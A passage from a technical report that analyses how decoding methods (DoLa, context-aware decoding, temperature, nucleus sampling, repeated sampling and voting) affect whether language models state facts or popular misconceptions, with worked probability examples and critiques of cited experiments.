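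DoLa has no counterpart to the extra weight on the expert, so its log-odds are simply:

DoLa log-odds = final-layer log-odds − early-layer log-odds

Among the tokens that pass the constraint, DoLa favors the one whose probability grows by the largest factor between the early layer and the final layer. A fact can therefore win if its probability rises even slightly relative to the misconception's, and lose if it falls slightly. Suppose the fact and the misconception have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20 at the early layer, and 0.60 and 0.30 at the final layer. The fact goes from 2.5 times as probable as the misconception to only twice as probable, so DoLa gives the misconception.

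The constraint also affects multiple-choice tests, where the evaluator adds up token scores for a fixed answer. Chuang and colleagues give each removed token a score of −1000, since minus infinity would make the totals unusable. An option with even one removed token ranks below any option with none. The ranking can therefore depend first on how many unlikely tokens each reference answer contains, and only then on the contrast between layers.

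### Do facts appear later than misconceptions?

DoLa is based on the assumption that facts emerge in the later layers, while the plausible wrong answer is already present in the earlier ones. Chuang and colleagues' preliminary evidence comes from LLaMA-7B naming the first Nigerian Nobel laureate. The model's next-token distributions were still changing in the last few layers for the name and the year, but had settled by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the". This suggests that factual content arrives late, but it doesn't show that false content arrives early. A wrong answer such as "24 hours" is as specific as a name or a year, so it may also arrive late.

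In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) offer partial support. They tracked predictions through the layers of four models and found that the first token of a multi-token correct answer needed more layers than the rest. The top predictions in early layers were mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the first layer's top predictions, but only about a third of the final layer's. Such an early layer favours words like "the" over both "Seattle" and "Olympia", so subtracting it may do little to separate the two.

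Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers also settle late. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B settled on its final choice of first token at layer 28.4 of 32 on average when it was confidently wrong, and at layer 27.3 when it was confidently right. In a tuned Qwen model with 36 layers, the two figures were almost identical. A method that favors tokens that emerge late would favor these errors too. Again, the questions were not chosen to test popular misconceptions, which might appear earlier than a mistake about an obscure person.

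The correct answer could even lead at an intermediate layer and then lose at the final one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that an answer can be decodable from intermediate layers without being the model's final answer. If DoLa's readout also favoured the correct answer at the layer it selects, subtracting that layer's scores would penalise the correct answer.

A more basic problem is that DoLa's early readout may contain hardly any information. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. The early readout averaged 11.75, almost the same as the 11.76 of a perfectly even distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. The final distribution averaged 1.37. Subtracting a perfectly even distribution shifts every log-probability by the same amount, so the order of the tokens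 doesn't change. The paper also found that DoLa's selection rule always picked the lowest layer available, which was layer 0 or layer 16 depending on which half of the layers it selected from, so the choice of layer did not adapt to the token.

Using the final output head on early layers may be part of the problem. Because these direct readouts can be unreliable, Gupta and colleagues instead use small translators that other researchers had trained for each layer. Yu and colleagues build their amateur by skipping some middle layers and running the rest, which lowers the entropy to 2.27. Either change could make the comparison more informative, but the fact's probability would still need to rise relative to the misconception's between the two distributions. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation acquired in training.

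### Adding a text

Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares a model with itself. The expert is the model with a supplied text in its prompt, and the amateur is the same model without that text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the formula:

score(x) = (1 + α) × z(x, with text) − α × z(x, without text)

This is the contrastive score with α in place of β. Shi and colleagues' motivating example is a LLaMA model that reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many times it has won. The text raises the probability of "Three" without making it the most likely answer, and CAD amplifies the increase. They set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for texts that conflict with what the model has learned.

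Suppose a model without a text gives the fact 0.20 and the misconception 0.70. A true text changes these to 0.45 and 0.50, so ordinary greedy decoding still gives the misconception. At α = 1, each answer's weight is its probability with the text, squared, divided by its probability without it:

fact: 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.01

misconception: 0.50² / 0.70 = 0.36

CAD therefore gives the fact. If the two answers are exchanged, the model starts with 0.70 on the fact and 0.20 on the misconception, and a false text changes these to 0.50 and 0.45. Ordinary decoding still gives the fact. CAD assigns the same two weights as before, but the misconception now has the larger one, 1.01, so CAD replaces a correct answer with a false one.

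### The power family and its reversal threshold

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, place CAD within a larger family of methods. Each raises the two probabilities to powers that add up to 1, then rescales the results:

q(x) ∝ p(x, without text)^(1 − τ) × p(x, with text)^τ

At τ = 0 the text has no influence, and at τ = 1 the model decodes as usual with the text in its prompt. Values in between are a compromise. CAD has τ = 1 + α, so it goes beyond ordinary use of the text. The log-odds change in a straight line with τ:

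log-odds at τ = (1 − τ) × log-odds without text + τ × log-odds with text

They cross zero at the reversal threshold, where the preferred answer changes:

τ* = −(log-odds without text) / (log-odds with text − log-odds without text)

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three states. In correction, the model is wrong without the text, and a true text makes the fact more likely than the misconception. In resistance, the model is right without the text, but a false text makes the misconception more likely, so a good method would have to resist the text. In agreement, the model favours the fact both with and without the text. The table gives an example of each state, followed by the two cases worked out above. Each pair of probabilities lists the fact first, and CAD uses α = 1.

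| Case | Without text | With text | τ* | Ordinary answer with text | CAD's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.50 | Fact | Fact |
| Resistance | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.50 | Misconception | Misconception |
| Agreement | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.10 | Below 0 | Fact | Fact |
| True text, too weak | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.50 | 1.09 | Misconception | Fact |
| False text, withstood | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.45 | 1.09 | Fact | Misconception |

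In the correction and resistance rows, ordinary decoding has already passed the threshold, so CAD only strengthens an existing preference. The fact could be kept in the resistance row only if τ were below 0.50, and no positive α makes τ that low.

CAD changes the greedy answer only when the threshold lies between 1 and 1 + α, as in the last two rows, where any α above 0.09 is enough. These rows fall outside the definitions of correction and resistance because the text has not changed which answer is most probable. The last row would count as agreement based on its probabilities alone, although its text is false.

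A τ above 1 can also make an answer end in the wrong place. Suppose that after a correct first word, the model gives stopping a probability of 0.30 without the text and 0.45 with it, with the remaining probability on continuing. Ordinary decoding continues, but CAD at α = 1 cuts the answer short. Jiang and colleagues show that the opposite shift makes a model run on after it has given the right answer. An exact-match test would count either answer as an error, even though the model had favoured the right fact.

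Their own method varies τ from token to token, raising it above 1 if the text increases the probability of the model's top choice and lowering it below 1 if the text decreases it. The adjustment is larger when the two distributions differ more. In both of the last two rows, the top probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50, so τ goes below 1. The model therefore keeps its original answer, whether that is the fact (when the text is false) or the misconception (when the text is true).

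No rule based only on these probabilities can get both rows right. The rows contain the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the rule must choose the same τ for each. If τ is above 1.09, the rule gets only the true-text row right, and if τ is below 1.09, it gets only the false-text row right. Getting both right would require evidence about whether the text is reliable, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model reliability.

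## Experiments that vary temperature and sampling

Few experiments directly test temperature on misconception questions, and those that do use old models. Two of them use TruthfulQA, one with GPT-3 and one with GPT-2, and neither settles whether sampling gets the model to state more facts. Newer and larger experiments vary the temperature on other tasks, such as recalling obscure facts or answering questions about a document. The wrong answers in those tasks are usually not popular beliefs, so the results apply only partly to misconceptions.

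### GPT-3 at temperature 1

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues repeated their main test on several sizes of GPT-3 with several prompts, sampling at temperature 1 instead of using greedy decoding. They either took a single random answer or drew 20 answers and kept the one with the highest log-probability per token. They scored the answers with GPT-judge. Larger models again did worse under both methods.

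This shows that greedy decoding did not cause the decline with size. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of temperature, because it compares models of different sizes at the same temperature. The same trend could appear even if every model scored a few points higher or lower than it did under greedy decoding. GPT-judge also counts a refusal as true, so even a clear rise in a model's score would not show that the model had given more facts.

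"Best of 20" may sound like a search for the truest answer, but it selects by probability, and it can bring back a misconception that a single sample would usually avoid. In the earlier missing-person example, "You must wait 24 hours" had a probability of 0.33 and "Report it immediately" had 0.45. Counting each word as one token, their average log-probabilities are:

"You must wait 24 hours": ln(0.33) / 5 = −0.22

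"Report it immediately": ln(0.45) / 3 = −0.27

The myth is less probable as a whole but has a higher average per token because it is longer. A single sample gives the myth a third of the time, while best of 20 gives it more than 99.9% of the time, because 20 draws almost always include it at least once.

### GPT-2 and the trouble with scoring

*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, 2024) compared greedy decoding with several kinds of sampling on TruthfulQA, using GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Greedy decoding had the lowest score. The table shows the methods already introduced in this report, with each sampling score averaged over three runs.

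| Decoding method | Answers scored as true |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 33.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.57 | 35.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.75 | 37.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.86 | 38.9% |
| Top-k, k = 15 | 40.1% |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 43.6% |
| Top-k, k = 184 | 42.1% |
| Sampling without truncation | 42.1% |

The top-p scores rise steadily as p increases and more tokens become candidates. This is roughly what theory predicts for a test on which the misconception is often the most probable answer. With p = 0.57, any token with a probability above 0.57 is the only candidate, so the model would always choose a misconception with a probability of 0.60, as it would under greedy decoding. Top-k with k = 15 always leaves 14 alternatives, however probable the top token is.

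Sampling also had a lot of room to improve the answers, because a random answer can't do any worse on a question that greedy decoding gets wrong. When Lin and colleagues had people rate greedy answers from a GPT-2 model of the same size, only 29.3% were truthful, and 20.8% were both truthful and informative.

The difficulty is how Zhou and colleagues scored the answers. GPT-judge was no longer available, so they used BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. An answer counts as true if its closest match among the true reference answers is more similar to it than its closest match among the false ones. Lin and colleagues had already checked this method against human verdicts. For answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, its verdicts matched the human ones on 75.3% of questions. Marking every answer false would have matched on 70.5%, and GPT-judge matched on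 91.9%.

A scorer this weak could favour sampling for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are true. Lin and colleagues warn that their reference answers can't cover everything a model might write, particularly for smaller models, which tend to give irrelevant answers. An irrelevant answer doesn't closely resemble either reference, so the scorer may mark it true or false almost at random. Random marking would average 50%, which is higher than the 33.8% for greedy decoding.

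If irrelevant answers score 50% and sampling changes nothing else, about half of the answers sampled without truncation would have to be irrelevant to produce the 42.1% score. That is a high share even for GPT-2, so some of the gain is probably real. Zhou and colleagues report no human ratings or informativeness score, so there is no good way to divide the eight-point gain between new facts, vague answers and scoring errors.

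Step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to explain why sampling did better on TruthfulQA. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sampling helped models solve reasoning problems, but they describe no reasoning text in their own TruthfulQA test. Sampling also didn't do better on every task. On one set of short programming tasks, Llama-2-7B scored 24.0% with greedy decoding and at most 22.1% with sampling, but on another programming set, greedy decoding scored 2.4% and the best sampling method scored 6.9%.

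### Random slips in longer texts

Older experiments on free text found the reverse, that greedy decoding produces fewer false statements. In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (2019), Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues gave a language model the titles and opening sentences of popular Wikipedia pages and let it continue. An automatic fact-checker then compared the first five sentences of each continuation with Wikipedia and labelled each sentence as supported, refuted or impossible to check.

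| Measure | Greedy | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, as a share of checkable sentences | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Supported, as a share of all sentences | 19.6% | 13.9% |
| Supported, as a share of all sentences, counting repeated facts once | 12.1% | 11.4% |

Greedy decoding produced a clearly smaller share of refuted claims. But its lead in supported sentences nearly disappears once repeats are removed, because greedy text often states the same thing several times. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, had the highest share of supported claims, at 84.5%, but was even more repetitive.

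Three years later, Lee, Ping and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 530 billion parameters (*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*). They measured what share of the names, dates and other named items in a generated text were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. For the largest model, this error rate was 20.9% with greedy decoding and 33.3% with top-p at 0.9. For the smallest, with 126 million parameters, it was 48.6% and 63.7%.

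Both papers attribute errors to randomness where a sentence needs one particular word. Lee and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birth year, where replacing 1961 with 1962 makes a true sentence false. Suppose a text contains ten such details and the model gives the correct version of each a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding gets all ten right, while sampling does so only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

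A shared misconception is a different kind of error because the most probable answer may be wrong. Lee and colleagues distinguish the facts in their test from the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and larger models made fewer errors on their test.

One of their examples is close to the problem of misconceptions. They gave the 530-billion-parameter model the false opening statement that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer. Greedy decoding continued with similar claims about eating too much red meat, sugar and fat, while the top-p sample linked alcohol to liver cancer. This single example shows how greedy decoding can continue a false pattern once that pattern is the most likely continuation. On average, though, greedy decoding made fewer errors even after false openings (28.0%, against 40.5% for top-p sampling).

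Lee and colleagues also proposed a compromise, called factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers p as a sentence goes on:

p at token t = max(ω, p × λ^(t − 1))

Here λ sets how fast p falls, and ω is its minimum. p returns to its full value at the start of each sentence. The idea is that the opening words can vary without harm, while later words often have to state a particular fact. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, p reaches its minimum at the twelfth token. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings cut the named-item error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%. This was close to greedy decoding's 39.9%, and the output was much less repetitive.

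The same rule would probably make a misconception more common. If the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to the misconception and 0.30 to the fact at the twelfth token, the misconception alone exceeds the limit of 0.3, so the rule excludes the fact.

### The temperature at which a correct answer breaks

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) measured how much sampling randomness it takes to make a model stop answering a question correctly. They tested five instruction-tuned models on three sets of factual questions. For each model and set, they chose 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, asking each question ten times per step. A question's "breaking temperature" is the first at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct.

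Accuracy fell with temperature for every model. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost the most, in some cases more than 60% of their accuracy. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost less. Answers that were numbers or places tended to stay correct at higher temperatures than answers that were people's names. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is because a name takes more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

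Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that a model initially answered correctly, so their experiment could not show whether a higher temperature corrects wrong answers. They deliberately left out questions that a model answered wrongly with confidence, which would include many misconceptions.

The breaking temperature also reflects a particular kind of competition. Suppose the fact has probability p, and n wrong answers each have a smaller probability r. From the rule that temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, the fact falls below half when:

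T > ln(p / r) / ln(n)

With the fact at 0.60 and the remaining 0.40 divided in different ways, the results are:

| Wrong answers | Temperature at which the fact falls below half |
|---|---|
| 1, with probability 0.40 | Never |
| 4, with probability 0.10 each | 1.3 |
| 400, with probability 0.001 each | 1.1 |

A single strong misconception can't push a leading fact's probability below half at any temperature. At T = 2 the fact still has 55%. Hundreds of stray tokens, each with negligible probability, push it below half soon after the temperature passes 1. A low breaking temperature, where the fact falls below half, is therefore mostly a sign of many weak competitors and is weak evidence of whether one popular error is close to winning.

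This may help explain another of their results. They expected facts that the model was less sure of, as measured by entropy, to break at lower temperatures. But the correlation between entropy and breaking temperature was only moderate, averaging −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Their entropy measure covered only the ten most likely tokens, so it left out the long tail that matters most at high temperatures.

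Ten trials per step also make the measurement noisy. If a model has a 60% chance of giving a fact, it will still give it in fewer than five of ten trials about 17% of the time. Because the procedure raises the temperature and records the first failure, chance tends to make facts look more fragile than they are.

### Newer models at temperatures 0 and 1

In more recent models, varying the temperature within the usual range can make almost no difference to the average score. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. The model has no access to documents and is prompted to state every value it remembers. Recall is complete if the answer includes all the verified values and no wrong ones, partial if it includes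 only some of them, and failed if it includes none or adds a wrong one.

They ran four open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1, keeping every other setting the same:

| Model | Complete recall, T = 1 | Complete recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.00% | 15.81% | 27.79% | 26.69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.66% | 20.93% | 23.03% | 22.67% |
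| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.67% | 22.49% | 24.41% | 23.03% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.79% | 11.33% | 29.52% | 30.44% |

The largest change in complete recall was 0.46 percentage points, or five questions. Failed recall changed by up to 1.37 points and was lower at temperature 0 in three of the four models. This is consistent with slightly fewer random slips, but the differences are too small and mixed to rely on. Qwen3.6-35B scored 17.00% for complete recall in the paper's main evaluation, which also used temperature 1. That score differs from its temperature 1 score in this experiment by more than the runs at different temperatures differed from each other, though some other detail of the set-up may have changed.

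Other factors had far larger effects than temperature. More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by 12.89 points, compared with 0.18 for the change in temperature. How often the training text mentions each account also seems to matter. Because the training data is undisclosed, Pan and colleagues instead counted the documents supporting each account in a large web collection. Complete recall was about 15 points higher when support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale.

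The task is similar to answering questions about misconceptions, in that a model may give only the more common of two accounts, just as it may give only the popular answer to a question about a myth. But reliable sources support both accounts here, and the model can get full marks by giving both, whereas it has to reject one answer when the question is about a misconception.

### Why the setting can matter so little

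One likely reason is that further training concentrates probability on a single answer. If a base model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a misconception and 0.40 to the fact, greedy decoding never gives the fact, while sampling at temperature 1 gives it 40% of the time. If instruction training then raises the misconception to 0.99 and lowers the fact to 0.01, sampling gives the fact only 1% of the time at temperature 1 and 9% at temperature 2. If training instead raises the fact to 0.99 and lowers the misconception to 0.01, sampling gives the misconception at these same low rates.

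The comparison by Huang and colleagues provides some evidence for this, since the instruction-tuned models gave far more wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 than their base versions did. At that level, sampling at temperature 1 would choose a different token only about one time in twenty. The models gave such answers to less than a tenth of the questions, so these are extreme cases of concentration and don't show how the typical answer changes.

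The models that Fastowski and colleagues tested were all instruction-tuned, yet they lost accuracy as the temperature rose towards 2, so concentration can't be the full explanation. Training makes the top answer harder to change, but how much harder depends on the model and the question.

By default, Pan and colleagues let models reason in writing before answering, so temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. A random choice early in the reasoning may lead the model to a different answer, or the model may correct it a few sentences later. The log-odds rule still holds for each token, but it no longer predicts how often the final answer will be right.

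An average can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. Pan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether the number of questions that moved from complete to incomplete recall differs from the number that moved the other way by more than chance would allow. They found no significant difference in any model. But the test gives much the same result whether five questions moved each way or fifty did. Greedy decoding's gains on some questions could therefore cancel out its losses on others, such as those about popular myths.

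Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its temperature. For their main results, Pan and colleagues used the recommended temperature for each model, which was 1.0 for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for OLMo 3. The developer of a commercial model decides whether users can change the temperature, so measuring its effect is of practical use only for models that let users set it.

### Questions about a supplied document

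People often recommend temperature 0 for answering questions about documents because they expect randomness to make models more likely to invent things. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this advice on 35 open-weight models. Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, generated fictional documents from a database, and so knew the correct answers in advance and ensured that no model could have learned them in training. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting.

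Some questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents. Any specific answer to these is a fabrication, and the right response is to say that the information is missing. Roig compared the temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware:

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
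| Finding facts in a single document | 42 of 90 | 48 of 90 |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 of 90 | 48 of 90 |

Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase fabrication for most models. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the right-hand column combines three temperatures, while temperature 0 is counted alone. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally noisy, each would come out best in 22 or 23 of the 90 cases. Temperature 0 came out best in 42, more than expected by chance.

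However, the average for temperature 0 was probably noisier than the averages for higher temperatures. Eight runs at temperature 0 produce much the same answers, so averaging them removes little of the random error, while runs at a higher temperature vary more and have a steadier average. Temperature 0 could therefore rank best or worst more often than the other settings by chance alone. The sizes of the differences between settings are more informative than the number of wins.

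Most of those differences were small. With the shortest documents, about 32,000 tokens in total, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about two percentage points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B, with a gap of 7.9 points. Fabrication sometimes rose with temperature. With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek V3.1's rate went from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1.

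Temperature 0 had a clearer disadvantage with long documents, where models sometimes began repeating themselves and never finished the answer. This happened up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. Once greedy decoding enters a loop, it tends to keep making the same choices, while a random choice can break the loop. A higher temperature may therefore improve a score just because the model finishes more answers, without changing which facts it favours.

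## What repeated sampling shows about fixed wrong answers

Researchers can distinguish a random slip from a wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time by asking the same question many times at a nonzero temperature, grouping the answers by meaning, and counting each group. An average score doesn't show this difference. If the wrong answers are scattered over many groups, sampling again or choosing the most common answer may well produce the correct one. If nearly all the wrong answers fall into one group, the model has a fixed wrong answer, and neither method is likely to help.

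### Sorting errors by how they repeat

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They then sorted the questions by the pattern of answers:

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines at least half the time | |
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | "Collar", 30 times out of 30 |
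| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half the time | "Caerleon" 29 times, the correct "Blaenavon" once |
| Two competing answers | Right and wrong answers at least 5 times each, with counts no more than 5 apart | "Q" 15 times, "X" 15 times |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 22 different names for the author of one novel |

These types cover 96% of the errors that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, made on TriviaQA. They can overlap, since a model may give the same wrong answer in 15 samples and many different answers in the other 15. They describe the pattern of errors, not the cause. The Caerleon question asks which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Few people have any belief about that, so a popular misconception is unlikely to explain an error on it.

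Orgad and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the final answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the shares of correct answers were:

| Questions | Greedy | One random sample | Vote of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, correct at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% |
| Many answers, correct at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% |

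The vote's scores of 99% and 0% follow almost directly from how the question types are defined. The greedy scores are more informative because the greedy answer was not one of the 30 samples. Across the four models tested, greedy decoding scored 5 to 14 points higher than a single sample on the mostly correct questions, and 4 to 17 points lower on questions where one wrong answer dominated. Theory predicts this trade-off, which is hard to see in an average over all questions.

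Sampling's advantage on the second group is somewhat exaggerated. The group includes only questions for which at least one of the 30 samples was right, so a random choice among those samples can't average zero. When none of the 30 was right, greedy decoding also scored about zero. Across all the questions, voting scored two to four points higher than greedy decoding in every model.

According to a footnote in the paper, lower temperatures generally produced less truthful answers across repeated trials. If this claim were about single answers, it would conflict with the paper's own results. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) scored two to nine points higher than one sample at temperature 1 in three of the four models, and one point lower in the fourth.

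The remark comes without figures, in a note explaining why the researchers stopped at 30 samples. They based that choice on how often at least one sample was correct, so the remark may concern the same measure. A lower temperature can reduce that measure while making single answers more accurate. Suppose a model gives the fact a probability of 0.70 on one question and 1/30 on another, with a single wrong answer taking the rest each time:

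| Measure, averaged over the two questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is correct | 37% | 42% |
| At least one of 30 samples is correct | 82% | 52% |

The footnote is therefore poor evidence that people should raise the temperature to get a truer answer.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of a fixed error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take a wrong greedy answer and draw 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers have the same meaning, they call the wrong answer a self-consistent error. Another language model compares the meanings and counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.

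If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1 and the correct answer has 0.10, all 15 samples will be wrong about 21% of the time at that temperature, but about 83% of the time at temperature 0.5. The model could therefore still have a fair chance of giving the correct answer at a higher temperature, even on a question where this study found a self-consistent error.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer across repeated samples. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

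Larger models may correct some consistent errors while becoming more confident in others that used to vary, so they don't necessarily keep the same misconceptions. Flawed test questions could also account for some of the consistent errors, because a better model won't learn to give a wrong reference answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions in a multiple-choice test on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the answer marked correct was wrong or more than one option was correct.

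Methods that look for disagreement between samples fail on fixed errors. Semantic entropy, one such method, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. If every answer means the same, the entropy is zero, whether that answer is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples, so the method rates them as more suspect than a fixed error.

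Many of these errors are probably not common misconceptions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Two models trained on large amounts of web text should share widespread myths more often than that, although the Llama model's greater size may have helped it avoid some. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from instruction training as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

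A model can even have a fixed answer without any relevant knowledge. Bradley took nine multiple-choice reading questions, removed the passages they were about, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions as well and asked the model to choose from the answers alone. It still chose some options far more often than others, and on one of the three lists the option it chose most often was the same as before. Some fixed errors may therefore come from the wording of an option rather than from a false belief in the training text.

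### How often a unanimous answer is wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured the problem on medical multiple-choice questions. They sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and checked those on which all eight agreed at once:

| Test | Questions with eight identical answers | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
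| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Agreement is still useful on the first three tests, where at least about four in five unanimous answers were right. On the expert questions, it is a very poor guide to whether an answer is right. The error rate also depends on the model. On MedQA, it was 6.2% for a medical reasoning model of the same size.

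Eight matching answers are weaker evidence of a fixed error than they may seem, because a model that gives an answer only 90% of the time will give it eight times in a row 43% of the time. Wang and colleagues challenged unanimous answers with an instruction to play devil's advocate, which changed none of the 746 unanimous votes on MedQA. Adding retrieved documents containing arguments against the answer changed only 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong votes, depending on the test, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

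### Votes across different models

Some researchers have different models answer once each, then take a vote. This tests whether the models make the same errors, but not how decoding changes any one model's answers.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 four-option questions, all at temperature 0. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models share misconceptions and that voting doesn't help.

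The first conclusion is plausible, but some of the 87% could arise by chance. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model gets wrong counts as 100% agreement. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Bradley's comparison of the 37 models allows for chance. For each pair of models, Bradley looked only at the questions that both got wrong, and every pair gave more matching answers than random choice would produce.

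The second conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 0.746. It lost to the best model partly because the weakest models had equal votes. The best model is the better choice for someone who already knows which one it is, but otherwise a vote could help.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. However, 15 independent random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time, so the figure is very weak evidence that they do.

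Voting does badly when models share the same wrong answer. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) selected 13,886 general-knowledge questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. A simple vote was right on 17.2% of them. Giving more weight to the models estimated to be more accurate raised this to 24.8%. The selection guarantees a low score for voting, but the gain from weighting shows that the outvoted models were sometimes right.

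### The surprisingly popular answer

One voting rule is designed for questions that most people get wrong. It picks the answer that is more common than respondents expected, rather than the most common answer. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, so many people say yes.

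Each respondent answers and also predicts how others will answer. Suppose 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. The rule picks "no" because it gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%. This can happen because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may also expect others to get it wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement.

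Ai and colleagues tested the rule on groups of four language models. On MMLU, a large set of four-option knowledge questions, it did worse than a simple vote in all 16 groups, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. On UltraFeedback, where the models choose the better of two responses, it beat the vote in 15 of 16 groups. MMLU is closer than UltraFeedback to questions about misconceptions, because its questions have factual answers.

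They also prove that, if the models' errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than voting does. For example, suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. Because the two reliable models always agree with each other, the rule's expected count is 2.33 votes for the right answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. Each gets two, so the rule favors the wrong answer as surprisingly popular.

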